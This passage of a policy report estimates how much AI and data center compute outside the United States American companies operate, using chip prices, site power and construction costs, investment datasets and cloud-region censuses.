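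Both figures are probably too high for the 775 projects, because not every American operator buys on Microsoft's scale and some operators elsewhere may also get good prices. Pilz and colleagues write that public projects often receive larger discounts, and nearly all the supercomputers in the dataset are public projects or public-private partnerships. If Nvidia gives European and Japanese national laboratories the same discounts as American ones, this offsets part of the large cloud companies' advantage.

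### Who makes the chips

The largest buyers can also avoid Nvidia's profit margin by designing their own chips. Epoch AI publishes the performance per dollar of each major chip relative to an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000. Dividing $26,000 by that ratio gives the chip cost of one H100e.

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) | Chip cost per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | $4,400 |
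| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | $5,900 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | $14,800 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.00 | $26,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.65 | $40,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.32 | $81,000 |

The table leaves out Nvidia's GB300. Epoch AI gives it a ratio of 2.33, but that figure apparently reflects the chip's faster 4-bit arithmetic. In H100e, which use 8-bit arithmetic, a GB300 counts the same as a GB200.

Epoch AI prices the Google and Amazon chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, and it warns that this makes the chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside customer. This is the right price for comparing investments because it is what Google and Amazon spend on the hardware, although it leaves out the cost of designing the chips.

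In-house chips should therefore raise the American share of compute above the American share of investment value, but they came too late to have much effect on spending by 2024. In the third quarter of that year, when data collection for the 775 projects ended, Trainium2 and TPU v6e chips made up only about $0.5 billion of the $32 billion in chip spending that Epoch AI tracks. The H100 and H200 made up 71%, and most operators outside China were buying the same chips.

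Chinese operators got less compute for their money. In late 2024, the H20, which Nvidia made to comply with US export controls, cost about 2.9 times as much as the H100 for the same performance. Even if all Chinese operators paid that much more per unit of compute, the American share would rise only to just under 50%, because Chinese operators account for so little of the recorded value.

### Compute per megawatt at four sites

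Chips also differ in how much compute they deliver for each megawatt, which determines how large a building they need.

| Site | Chips | Compute | IT power | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,475,000 H100e | 1,246 MW | 1,184 |
| Colossus 1, Memphis | Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 | 276,000 H100e | 340 MW | 812 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon Trainium2 | 818,000 H100e | 1,037 MW | 789 |
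| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 81,000 H100e | 170 MW | 476 |

The figures for Colossus 2 are Epoch AI's latest. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* listed the site at 946 MW in August 2026. The site has grown since then and now has more power and more compute than New Carlisle.

Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much compute per megawatt as Horinger and 1.5 times as much as Amazon's New Carlisle site. The age of the chips matters as well as the supplier. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* describes a site with the same owner as Colossus 2 but mostly older Nvidia chips. That site gets almost the same compute per megawatt as New Carlisle.

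The gap in compute per megawatt between Amazon and Huawei may widen. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* projects that the next buildings at New Carlisle, which will use Trainium3 chips, will add 928,000 H100e on 888 MW, or about 1,045 H100e per megawatt. The next AI building to start up at Horinger after 2026 is due to use Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, and Epoch AI's projection for it works out to about 274 H100e per megawatt.

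Dividing Epoch AI's cost estimates by these compute figures gives about $48,000 per H100e at New Carlisle and $79,000 at Horinger. As in the earlier comparison of five Asian sites, Epoch AI calculated both costs by multiplying IT power by one standard rate. The estimates therefore don't reflect what Amazon or Huawei paid, and the ratios can't test investment value as a measure of compute. Epoch AI notes that real costs vary with the hardware, the negotiated price, the local labor market and tax breaks.

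Using actual chip prices can reverse which site costs more per unit of compute. At $12 million per megawatt, the building costs about $15,200 per H100e at New Carlisle and $10,100 at Colossus 2. Adding the chips from the price table, but not the rest of the servers or the network, brings the total to about $21,100 for New Carlisle, with Trainium2, and $24,900 for Colossus 2, at GB200 prices. By this estimate, Amazon's site is about 15% cheaper than Colossus 2, whereas Epoch AI's standard rate makes it 50% more expensive. A similar calculation is not possible for Horinger, because Huawei makes its own chips and does not publish what they cost to produce.

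### Construction costs from Tokyo to Shanghai

Turner & Townsend's 2025 index gives construction costs for conventional air-cooled data centers in cities around the world. *Singapore ranked world's 2nd-most expensive market for data center construction* (Ngo, 2025) adds several Asian cities from the same index. The table's last column adds $26 million per megawatt for AI hardware, on the assumption that its price is the same everywhere.

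| City | Construction, $ million per MW | With AI hardware, $ million per MW |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 15.2 | 41.2 |
| Singapore | 14.5 | 40.5 |
| Zurich | 14.2 | 40.2 |
| Kuala Lumpur | 11.4 | 37.4 |
| Paris | 10.8 | 36.8 |
| Lagos | 10.5 | 36.5 |
| Columbus, Ohio | 9.8 | 35.8 |
| Shanghai | 6.1 | 32.1 |

Construction in Tokyo costs 2.5 times as much as in Shanghai, but a complete AI data center costs only 28% more. Without Shanghai, the range in total cost shrinks to 15%.

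Assuming equal hardware prices is reasonable outside countries under export controls, because equipment makers sell worldwide. KPMG's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the Global Data Centre Market* (2026) found that construction costs per megawatt are 26% higher in the United Kingdom ($8.5 million) than in Spain ($6.7 million). For the electrical and mechanical equipment that owners supply themselves, the gap between the most and least expensive European markets was only 8%. KPMG's figures cover cloud sites and exclude servers and chips, but the market for chips is even more international.

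Construction costs have risen since. International Business Times' *US Data Center Construction Costs Surge 13%* (2026) cites newer Turner & Townsend research that attributes the increase to demand for computing, tight electricity supplies and rushed building schedules. MEED's *AI data centre boom strains the foundations of construction* (2026) describes similar pressure on labor, cooling systems and specialist equipment in other markets. The Middle East is now the cheapest region, averaging $9.93 million per megawatt, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Middle East ranked most cost-competitive for data centre builds*.

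Microsoft and a Japanese company face similar building costs in Tokyo, so location affects the American share only if American companies and others build in different places. In an extreme case where American companies built everything at Tokyo prices and everyone else built at Lagos prices, the ratio q would be 0.89, and the American share of compute would fall from 48% to 45%. Location has a larger effect on investment figures that cover only a building, because they include no hardware spending to dilute the difference in building costs.

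### A 400 MW data center in China and the United States

ChinaTalk combines construction and chip costs in a comparison of two hypothetical 400 MW data centers, one in each country, each filled with as much hardware as its power allows. In each data center, cooling and other overheads, ordinary processors, and storage use 88 MW, leaving 312 MW for AI hardware.

That is enough for 2,154 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks in the American site, at $2.6 million each. The Chinese site could have 520 of Huawei's CloudMatrix384 systems at $8 million each, or about 29,500 eight-chip H200 servers at $450,000 each. ChinaTalk was writing after the US government had decided to allow H200 sales to China.

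ChinaTalk measures performance in PFLOPS (10¹⁵ operations per second) and doesn't use the chips' peak rates, because chips often sit idle while they wait for data from memory. It multiplies each system's memory bandwidth by 200 operations per byte, a typical value for large training jobs. For the American site:

576 TB/s per rack × 2,154 racks × 200 operations per byte ≈ 248,000 PFLOPS

ChinaTalk gives the costs and the performance separately. Dividing one by the other produces the last column of this table.

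| Site | Construction | AI hardware | Total | Usable performance | PFLOPS per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, GB200 | $4.0 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.6 billion | 248,000 PFLOPS | 25,800 |
| China, CloudMatrix384 | $2.4 billion | $4.2 billion | $6.6 billion | 128,000 PFLOPS | 19,500 |
| China, H200 | $2.4 billion | $13.8 billion | $16.2 billion | 227,000 PFLOPS | 14,000 |

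By ChinaTalk's figures, a Chinese data center using H200s has almost as much total performance as an American one but costs 69% more, so it delivers only 54% as much performance per dollar. Huawei's system does better, at 75%. These numbers don't support ChinaTalk's conclusion that, with the H200, China's savings on construction and other bills would give it similar performance per dollar to an American data center.

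China's lower running costs narrow the gap but don't close it. ChinaTalk estimates that electricity and staff would cost nearly $800 million over three years in the United States and about $380 million in China. Including these costs raises the H200 site's performance per dollar to 57% of the American figure.

The price of the H200 servers is uncertain, and ChinaTalk gives a range of $322,500 to $500,000. Even at the bottom of that range, the Chinese site would deliver 70% as much compute per dollar as the American site. To match the American site, it would have to buy the servers for just under $200,000 each.

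The American hardware bill, however, looks too low at about $15.5 billion per gigawatt of IT power, compared with Epoch AI's $26 billion. ChinaTalk's figure is lower partly because it omits ordinary processors, storage and, for the GB200 but not the H200, networking between racks. A reader also noted in the comments that the total is far below the $40–60 billion per gigawatt that Nvidia's chief executive usually mentions.

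At Epoch AI's rate, the American site would cost $13.4 billion and deliver about 18,600 PFLOPS per $1 billion. The H200 site would then reach 75% of the American figure at the middle price and 98% at the lowest. ChinaTalk's conclusion therefore holds only if we combine a high cost estimate for the American hardware with the lowest for the Chinese hardware, and ignore the processors and storage that the Chinese site would also need.

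The American site is further ahead when compute is measured in H100e, which count peak performance. Epoch AI counts a GB200 chip as about 2.5 H100e, and an H200 has the same peak rate as an H100. The American site would therefore have about 392,000 H100e and the Chinese one 236,000, or 40,800 and 14,500 per $1 billion. (ChinaTalk writes that the H200 site has the higher peak performance, apparently because it used a data-sheet figure for the H200 that assumes the shortcut for data with many zeros.) Because H100e count peak performance, they may exaggerate the advantage of newer chips for work limited by memory.

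These prices also apply only if the chips are available. ChinaTalk notes that Huawei depends on a shrinking stockpile of foreign memory chips and can't make many CloudMatrix systems. A Chinese operator might therefore have the money for a data center but be unable to get enough chips to fill it.

### Combining the effects

The ratios multiply when several effects occur together. In the case most favorable to the American share, American companies spend a year later than the others (1.32), have all the advantage that the AI label suggests (1.38) and get Microsoft's full hardware discount (1.29). The combined q is about 2.35, and the American share of compute is 68%. In the least favorable case, American companies spend a year earlier (0.76), build in much more expensive cities (0.89) and have neither of the other advantages, so the combined q is 0.67 and their share is 38%.

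Both extremes are unlikely, and the effects overlap because projects labeled as AI are probably also newer. Site purpose and discounts both favor American operators, location matters little, and timing could favor either American or other operators. Investment value therefore probably understates the American share of AI compute among the recorded projects. But 48% may not be too low for all compute outside the United States, because including the missing Chinese projects would lower the American share.

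### Testing investment value against known compute

Richardson and colleagues left testing the proxy to future research. This is hard because very few owners disclose both their spending and their chips.

The GPU cluster data that Pilz and colleagues collected comes closest to allowing such a test. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the dataset, it uses the owner's reported hardware cost where there is one. Otherwise it estimates the cost by multiplying the number of chips by their price, adding 64% for the rest of each server and a further 23% for the network between servers, and subtracting the 15% discount. Only the reported costs can test the proxy, because the estimated ones are calculated from chip counts.

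Pilz and colleagues write that their estimates "significantly diverge" from the costs that owners reported. This is a reason for caution about using investment value to measure compute, although the reported costs are also flawed. Most come from public projects, which may get unusual discounts. Some are planned contract values, and some include several years of running costs. Pilz and colleagues also chose the 15% discount partly because it brought their estimates closest to the reported costs, so the two sets of figures are not fully independent.

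Individual systems can depart far from the trend of 32% more compute per dollar each year. Summit, the leading AI supercomputer in 2019, cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. Colossus 1, the leader in March 2025, had an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion, or 35 times as much, and more than 50 times Summit's performance. It therefore delivered only around one and a half times as much compute per dollar. Six years of progress at the trend rate should have given about five times as much. Summit's discount of nearly 50% explains at most a factor of two. The rest could come from the estimate for Colossus, which might be wrong by a factor of three.

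Two models of Colossus 1 do give similar hardware costs per H100e. Pilz and colleagues' estimate of $7 billion for 200,000 chips, all of them H100s or H200s, is $35,000 per H100e. Epoch AI's later estimate, which starts from power, implies about $32,000. This suggests that neither model is badly wrong for a site full of Nvidia chips, but the teams overlap, and the comparison doesn't include a bill from the owner.

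A few companies have published enough to try comparing investment with compute at a single site. According to the analyst firm theCUBE Research, the French AI developer Mistral borrowed $830 million for a data center near Paris with 13,800 GB300 chips and 44 MW of capacity. The chips amount to about 34,900 H100e, so the loan comes to $23,800 per H100e. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, a 44 MW site would cost about $1.3 billion, or $37,800 per H100e. The loan may not cover the whole project, and Mistral may rent the building. A researcher who recorded $830 million as the investment value could therefore understate the cost by more than a third, even with an almost exact figure for the compute.

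Amazon's New Carlisle site has an even larger gap. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) gives the investment as $11 billion, only 28% of Epoch AI's estimate. At $12 billion per gigawatt, the building, land and utility works for the site's current 1,037 MW would cost about $12.4 billion, so the $11 billion probably leaves out the chips. If so, dividing it by the site's 818,000 H100e gives $13,400 per H100e, which understates the full cost of the compute.

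The 775-project dataset could support a modest test, since it includes GPU counts where sources give them. A researcher could take the projects with both a GPU count and an investment value, look up the chip type, and check whether each investment value includes the hardware. Comparing total dollars per H100e for American and other operators would give a direct estimate of q. Public supercomputers would probably dominate the sample, so the estimate would provide little evidence about the large American cloud sites that make up most of the 48%.

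## Who operates data centers outside the United States

American companies operate 48% of the recorded investment in data centers outside the United States. Companies working in their own country operate 11%, and Chinese companies 5%. For another 36%, Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator. Their full results, rounded to whole percentages, are:

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
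|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Chinese, counting only sites outside China | 6% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Neither American nor Chinese (total of the next three rows) | 74% | 47% | 65% | 44% |
| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unattributed | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

Rounding explains most of the small mismatches between the rows and their totals, but not the one for AI projects, where 27%, 6% and 65% add up to only 98%. At least one of those figures must be off by about a point, which is too little to affect any conclusion.

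The unattributed group has about 410 projects worth $130 billion, an average of $0.3 billion each. That is about a quarter of the average for American-operated projects.

American companies operate 56% of AI investment value and 48% of all investment value. This difference is not evidence that they are especially strong in AI, because Richardson and colleagues identified the operator for 75% of AI value but only 64% of all value, perhaps because AI projects get more press. Among projects with a known operator, the American share is 75% both for AI and for all investment.

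If we also leave out Chinese companies' sites inside China, American companies have 80% of the attributed value across all projects and 75% in AI. Domestic companies have 18% across all projects and 25% in AI. The 56% is therefore weak evidence that American companies are more dominant in AI than in other kinds of computing.

### Where American and Chinese companies operate

American and Chinese companies mostly operate in different countries. Richardson and colleagues compared the two groups by investment value in each host country.

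| Operators with recorded investment | Number of countries | Where they are |
|---|---|---|
| American but not Chinese | 26 | Mostly the Americas, Europe and parts of the Middle East |
| Chinese but not American | 8 | Mostly Africa (including Ghana, Zambia and Senegal) and South Asia (including Bangladesh) |
| Both | 5 | Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia |
| Neither | 84 | The rest of the 123 countries with at least one project |

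Richardson and colleagues describe American companies as the only source of "operator-linked" value in the 26 countries. But the comparison appears to cover only American and Chinese operators, so some of these countries may also have domestic operators. The 84 countries in the last row have a domestic operator, another foreign operator, no identified operator or no published sums.

In the five countries with both, American companies usually have the larger share. The exception is Namibia, where the two are even.

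Counting countries, like counting projects, overstates the Chinese presence because it ignores the size of the investments. China is presumably one of the eight countries with only Chinese operators, which leaves at most 12 countries where Chinese companies operate abroad. Chinese companies have about $4 billion invested in those countries, or roughly $0.3 billion per country. American companies have $173 billion in 31 countries, or $5.6 billion per country. Richardson and colleagues' map could show a country with one small Huawei data center in solid red and a country with several billion dollars of American investment in equally solid blue.

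In some large markets, such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. It is unclear whether that figure is for each country or for all of them together. They point out that the US government would have few ways to influence these sites except export controls and diplomacy. But the figure includes projects not attributed to any operator, so an American company may turn out to run some of them.

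### Chinese companies in China are not foreign

Richardson and colleagues write that foreign companies operate about 53% of the investment value outside the United States. This figure is the sum of the shares operated by American companies (48%), Chinese companies (5%) and other foreign companies (0%), so Alibaba is counted as a foreign company even in its home city of Hangzhou.

Only 1% of the value is in Chinese companies' projects outside China. The other 4 percentage points belong with the domestic operators:

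| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign, counting all Chinese companies as foreign | 38% | 53% | 34% | 56% |
| Foreign, corrected | 36% | 49% | 29% | 56% |
| Domestic, corrected | 12% | 15% | 21% | 19% |
| Unattributed | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

Foreign companies still operate more than three times as much investment as domestic ones, but the correction lowers their share from 53% to 49%, which is no longer a majority regardless of who runs the unattributed projects. If domestic companies ran all of those projects, they would have 51% of the value. This is very unlikely, since the unattributed projects make up 36% of the value and foreign companies would need just over 1 percentage point of that, or about $4 billion, to reach a majority.

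Investment that the search missed inside China is the bigger reason to doubt a foreign majority, because nearly all of it would be domestic. Each additional $10 billion would lower the foreign share by about 1.3 percentage points. The corrected figures therefore describe countries outside the United States better if China is excluded.

### What the unattributed projects allow

The 48% is a minimum for the recorded projects, because it counts none of the unattributed value as American. If u is the fraction of that value that American companies really operate, then:

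US share of all investment = 48% + 36% × u

US share of AI investment = 56% + 25% × u

Since u is between 0 and 1, the American share is between 48% and 84% for all projects and between 56% and 81% for AI projects. American companies would need to operate only about 6% of the unattributed value, or $7 billion, to reach half of the total for all projects.

| Assumption about the unattributed value | All investment | AI investment |
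|---|---|---|
| American companies operate none of it | 48% | 56% |
| Their share of it equals their share of the number of projects with a known operator | 62% | 70% |
| Their share of it equals their share of the value with a known operator | 75% | 75% |
| American companies operate all of it | 84% | 81% |

Richardson and colleagues mention the 75% figure for all projects and suggest that 48% may understate the American role in existing data centers. They note that planned projects often have no announced operator yet. A developer may have a site and a budget before it signs a cloud company as a tenant, and that tenant could well be American.

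But 75% is probably too high for all projects. It would require American companies to operate projects that account for 27 of the 36 unattributed percentage points. American companies have a recorded role of any kind in projects that make up 68% of the total value, including the 48% they operate, so they have a recorded role in at most 20 of those 36 points. The other 7 would have to come from projects that an American company operates but for which no source in the dataset mentions any American company. That can happen at planned sites, but it seems unlikely to be common among expensive projects, which get the most press.

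The size of the unattributed projects also suggests that they differ from the others. They are worth about half as much on average as projects with a known operator, and American-operated projects are by far the largest among those with a known operator. The table therefore includes an estimate based on the number of projects, which would give American companies 38% of the unattributed value instead of 75%.

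Some of the unattributed projects may have no company operating them, since a university or ministry can run its own supercomputer. Richardson and colleagues do not explain how they classified such cases. If they left the operator blank, those projects are listed as unattributed but operated domestically.

For all projects, 48% to 68% is therefore a more realistic range than 48% to 84%. The same reasoning does not lower the upper limit for AI projects. American companies have some role in 93% of AI value, so they could be operating every unattributed AI project.

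The Chinese share could also rise, from 5% to 41% if Chinese companies operated all the unattributed projects. However, projects in which Chinese companies have any recorded role also make up 5% of the value, so there is almost no sign of Chinese companies in the unattributed projects.

Richardson and colleagues suggest investigating these projects as future work. This should be easier now than in 2024, because many of the planned sites will have opened or announced an operator. A researcher could start with the most expensive projects, since identifying the operators of a few multi-billion-dollar projects would narrow the range more than identifying those of hundreds of small ones.

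### From a share abroad to a share of the world

Richardson and colleagues also estimate how much of the whole world's compute the US government could claim jurisdiction over. They add the compute inside the United States, where the territorial principle applies, to the American-operated part of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

The United States has 54% of the world's data center capacity, and other countries have the remaining 46%. American companies operate an estimated 48% of the capacity outside the United States, and adding this to all the capacity inside the country gives 76% of the world total. For AI data centers, the estimate uses 56% instead of 48%, which gives 80%. The 76% includes foreign companies' data centers in the United States, so it is larger than the share that American companies operate.

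Data centers in the United States account for 54 of the 76 percentage points. An error in the American share abroad changes the world figure by less than half as much, because that share applies to only 46% of the total. If the American share abroad were between 48% and 84%, the full range for all projects, the world figure would be between 76% and 93%. The range for AI projects, 56% to 81%, would put it between 80% and 91%.

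The two numbers in the formula measure different things. The 54% comes from *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* (2025), a summary by the market research firm Synergy Research Group of the large data centers that 19 cloud and internet companies ran at the end of 2024. The 48% comes from a broader list.

| | The 54% | The 48% |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Megawatts of IT load | Dollars of reported investment |
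| Sites | Large data centers of 19 companies | Data centers, clouds and supercomputers of any size |
| Status | Operating | Operating and planned |
| Operator of a leased building | The cloud or internet company that leases it | Either the tenant or the building's operator |
| Date | End of 2024 | Announcements up to the third quarter of 2024 |

Richardson and colleagues describe the 54% as a share of worldwide compute capacity, but the figure covers only data centers with less than half of that capacity. According to Synergy Research Group's *The World's Total Data Center Capacity is Shifting Rapidly to Hyperscale Operators* (2025), the large cloud and internet companies had 44% of worldwide data center capacity in early 2025. Another 22% was in buildings that rent space to other customers, and 34% was in other companies' own facilities.

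The American share of this wider total is less certain. Kuehn and Chawla put it at nearly half, while Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) gives "well over half". The choice makes little difference to the result. The formula gives 73% of world capacity with 48% in place of 54%, and 77% with 55%, the newer figure for large data centers in Synergy's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* (2025).

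A more serious problem is that much of the remaining 46% is in China. Synergy Research Group found that China has about a third of the capacity of large data centers outside the United States. Chinese companies' sites inside China make up only 4% of the value in the 775-project dataset, and Richardson and colleagues apparently recorded no American operators there. Applying the 48% to all foreign capacity therefore attributes a large amount of capacity in China to American companies that probably don't operate it.

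We can correct for this by treating China separately. Suppose American companies operate nothing in China and that none of the unattributed projects are there. Their share of the rest of the dataset's value is then 50%. If this share applies to the two thirds of foreign capacity outside China, American companies operate about 33% of all foreign capacity:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.33) = 0.69

The same calculation with other assumptions about the unattributed projects gives:

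| Assumption about the unattributed value | US share outside the US and China | US share outside the US | US jurisdiction over world capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies operate none of it | 50% | 33% | 69% |
| It resembles the attributed value outside China | 80% | 53% | 79% |
| American companies operate all of it | 88% | 58% | 81% |

The original 76% is inside this range because its two errors roughly cancel out. It counts none of the unattributed projects as American, which makes it too low, but it also gives China too little weight, which makes it too high. The match is partly luck, and it does not confirm the 48%. The correction also rules out 93%, since American companies would have to operate data centers in China to reach that figure.

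The result still assumes that American companies' share of large data centers equals their share of the investment in the dataset. Their share of large data centers may be higher, because the dataset includes national supercomputers and small local sites, which Synergy Research Group's count leaves out. At the end of 2024, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 59% of the world's large data center capacity, including their sites in the United States. Meta, also American, was the next largest.

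The 80% estimate for AI has a different flaw. It uses the 54% location share for all large data centers, although AI compute is more concentrated in the United States. Pilz and colleagues put the American share of AI supercomputer performance at about 75% and China's at 15%, which leaves 10% for all other countries. If American companies operate nothing in China, the US government could claim jurisdiction over between 75% and 85% of AI supercomputer performance. The 80% is in the middle of that range, but most of it should come from location and much less from American operators abroad.

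The United States' share of large data center capacity rose from 52% in late 2022 to 55% in late 2025. Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026) lists 15 American states or metropolitan areas among the world's 20 largest data center locations, up from 13 two years earlier. If the American share keeps rising, the nationality of operators abroad will matter less for the world total, even if American companies keep the same share of foreign sites.

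### Announcements since the third quarter of 2024

Data center investment has grown so quickly that the sample of 775 projects is already out of date. Companies announced more than $270 billion of cross-border data center investment in 2025, according to UNCTAD figures reported by Real Asset Insight. The United States received $29 billion of this. The other $241 billion or so, which excludes companies' investment in their own countries, equals two thirds of the dataset's total for all years. UNCTAD's *Global Investment Trends Monitor* (2026) relies on commercial databases of announced projects, so its figures share many of the weaknesses of the dataset's sums.

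The investors have also become more varied. Trade Treasury Payments' *A stark contrast in FDI investment in high-income vs low-income countries* lists $74 billion of investment from the United States, $28 billion from China and $25 billion from Canada, plus a $43 billion campus in France by the UAE fund MGX. It is not entirely clear whether the three national totals cover only data centers. If they do, American companies account for about 31% of the foreign investment outside the United States. This is not directly comparable with the 48%, because an investor may not operate the site. Still, the share of other foreign operators rounded to zero in 2024 but probably would not now.

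Google's $15 billion project in Visakhapatnam, India, is the simplest to classify and counts as an American AI project. *Google faces backlash against India data centre* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that it would be the company's largest data center outside the United States, that construction has started, and that local opposition is growing. A researcher might record the opposition as a setback if it became a major barrier. *Google's $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that the site will have three campuses and should open its first phase in 2028.

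The joint project of Amazon's cloud business (AWS) and the Saudi company HUMAIN is harder to record. Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN announce groundbreaking AI Zone to accelerate AI adoption* puts the investment at more than $5 billion, but this includes cloud services and training as well as infrastructure. The project is separate from the $5.3 billion that Amazon is spending on ordinary cloud data centers in Saudi Arabia. Amazon announced those earlier, so they may already be in the dataset.

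The two companies have since described the project's size in ways that are hard to reconcile. In November 2025, they planned up to 150,000 AI chips from Nvidia and Amazon, according to Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025). If these were all Nvidia chips that need as much power as those at Stargate UAE, they would use about 290 MW and the site would cost about $11 billion at Epoch AI's standard rate. Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026) reports a smaller plan of up to 50 MW by 2028, which would power about 26,000 of the same chips and cost about $1.9 billion. The companies may add more later, but recording $5 billion today could overstate the planned capacity by more than half.

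It is also unclear who would operate the AI Zone, because AWS and HUMAIN plan to "provide, deploy and manage" the chips together. The project would probably count as American because AWS is on the default list. If HUMAIN were treated as the operator, the project would count as domestic, since HUMAIN belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

MGX is an investor, so its campus in France would probably count as unattributed until someone confirms who will run it. Classifying the campus as Emirati would raise the "other foreign" share from about zero to 11%.

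China's plans are far larger, but they cover a network of sites rather than a single project. Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reports that the government is preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of data centers. The state-owned companies China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of them. Both are on the default list, so any sites they run would count as Chinese, and as domestic after the correction above. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the plan would connect the sites into one network by 2028 and require local suppliers to provide at least 80% of the core technology.

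The 2 trillion yuan may not be new money. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials gave the same total in January 2025, when they published guidelines for national data infrastructure. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a government spokesperson forecast 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of direct investment, mostly by companies, in computing networks from 2026 to 2030. The 4 trillion yuan probably includes much of the 2 trillion and may also include Alibaba's planned $53 billion, so adding the three sums would probably count some investment twice.

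The table shows how the American share would change if each announcement were the only addition to the $360 billion dataset.

| Announcement | Reported sum | Likely operator entry | US share after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Visakhapatnam | $15 billion | American | 50% |
| AWS and HUMAIN, Riyadh | $5 billion | American, possibly domestic | 49% (47% if domestic) |
| MGX campus, France | $43 billion | Unattributed | 43% |
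| China's national data center network | $295 billion | Chinese | 26% |
| China's computing networks, 2026–2030 | $589 billion | Chinese | 18% |

The last two rows show why national plans don't belong in a list of projects. Adding either one would replace the American lead with a Chinese one, although neither names individual sites. The comparison would also be unfair, because the dataset has no similar row for everything that American companies plan to spend abroad. Trivium China puts the combined capital spending of the large American cloud companies at $760 billion for 2026 alone, compared with about $60 billion a year for the 2 trillion yuan plan. Much of the American money will stay in the United States, but even a small part of it spent abroad would affect the comparison. It would be better to add Chinese data centers one at a time, as each gets a location, an operator and a budget.

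Adding only the sites in India, Saudi Arabia and France would lower the American share to 46%. If an American company operates the French campus, the share would instead rise to 56%. Including Stargate UAE, which also has no confirmed operator, would widen the range to 42–59%.

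## What other ways of measuring show

The 48% comes from press reports and announced investment sums. Other researchers have used cloud providers' websites, chip makers' sales, customs records, satellite images and foreign investment statistics. These sources have different errors, so it is useful to see where they agree. But the percentages often measure different things, because compute can be counted as American by its location, operator, owner or user.

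### Counting cloud regions

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) was the first attempt to map where in the world anyone can rent AI compute. Customers who rent AI chips from a cloud provider have to choose a region, which is a cluster of connected data centers in one area, and the provider's website shows which chips each region offers. The researchers listed every region of six large providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) as of October 2023, matched each to a country, and recorded which of five Nvidia chips it offered.

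They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the chips. China had more of them than the United States, but the order reverses for newer chips:

| Regions offering | World | United States | China | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the five chips | 101 | 22 | 27 | 22% |
| A100 (launched in 2020) | 48 | 18 | 9 | 38% |
| H100 (the newest at the time) | 9 | 8 | 0 | 89% |

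Export controls explain why no region in China offered the H100, but they don't explain why only one region outside the United States, in the Netherlands, offered it. One expert the researchers interviewed assumed that almost all new chips go to North America first.

The census's main weakness is that it counts each region as one, whether the region has a few hundred chips or a hundred thousand. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, three of them from the large cloud companies, and none could or would give the number of chips in any region. The experts generally agreed that American regions probably have more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere. The census also left out Google's own TPUs.

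### Cloud regions by the provider's nationality

A larger census followed in 2025. In *人工智能计算主权* (a Chinese repost of their English paper on compute sovereignty), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu separated three questions: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centers, and which country's companies supplied the chips. They added three European providers, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud, bringing the total to nine providers, which together have about 70% of the world market.

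The nine providers had 225 regions, according to ITPro, and 132 of them, in 33 countries, offered AI chips. The United States had 26 of the 132, China had 22 and the EU had 27. Nine of the 33 countries had only chips suited to running finished models, not to training new ones. The NZ Herald, which reprinted a New York Times article on the study, gives the figures by provider nationality, as of the end of 2024:

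| Provider's nationality | AI regions | Share of world total | Outside the provider's home country |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 87 | 66% | 63 |
| Chinese | 39 | 30% | 19 |
| European | 6 | 5% | Not given |

The most useful comparison with the 775 projects excludes the United States. American companies run 63 of the remaining 106 AI regions, or 59%. In the 775-project dataset, they operate 56% of AI investment value.

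Chinese providers run 20 of the 22 regions in China. The other two belong to foreign providers, presumably Amazon or Microsoft, which both offer cloud services there through local partners. Excluding China as well leaves 84 regions. American companies run about 61 of them, or 73%, which is close to their 75% share of AI investment with a known operator.

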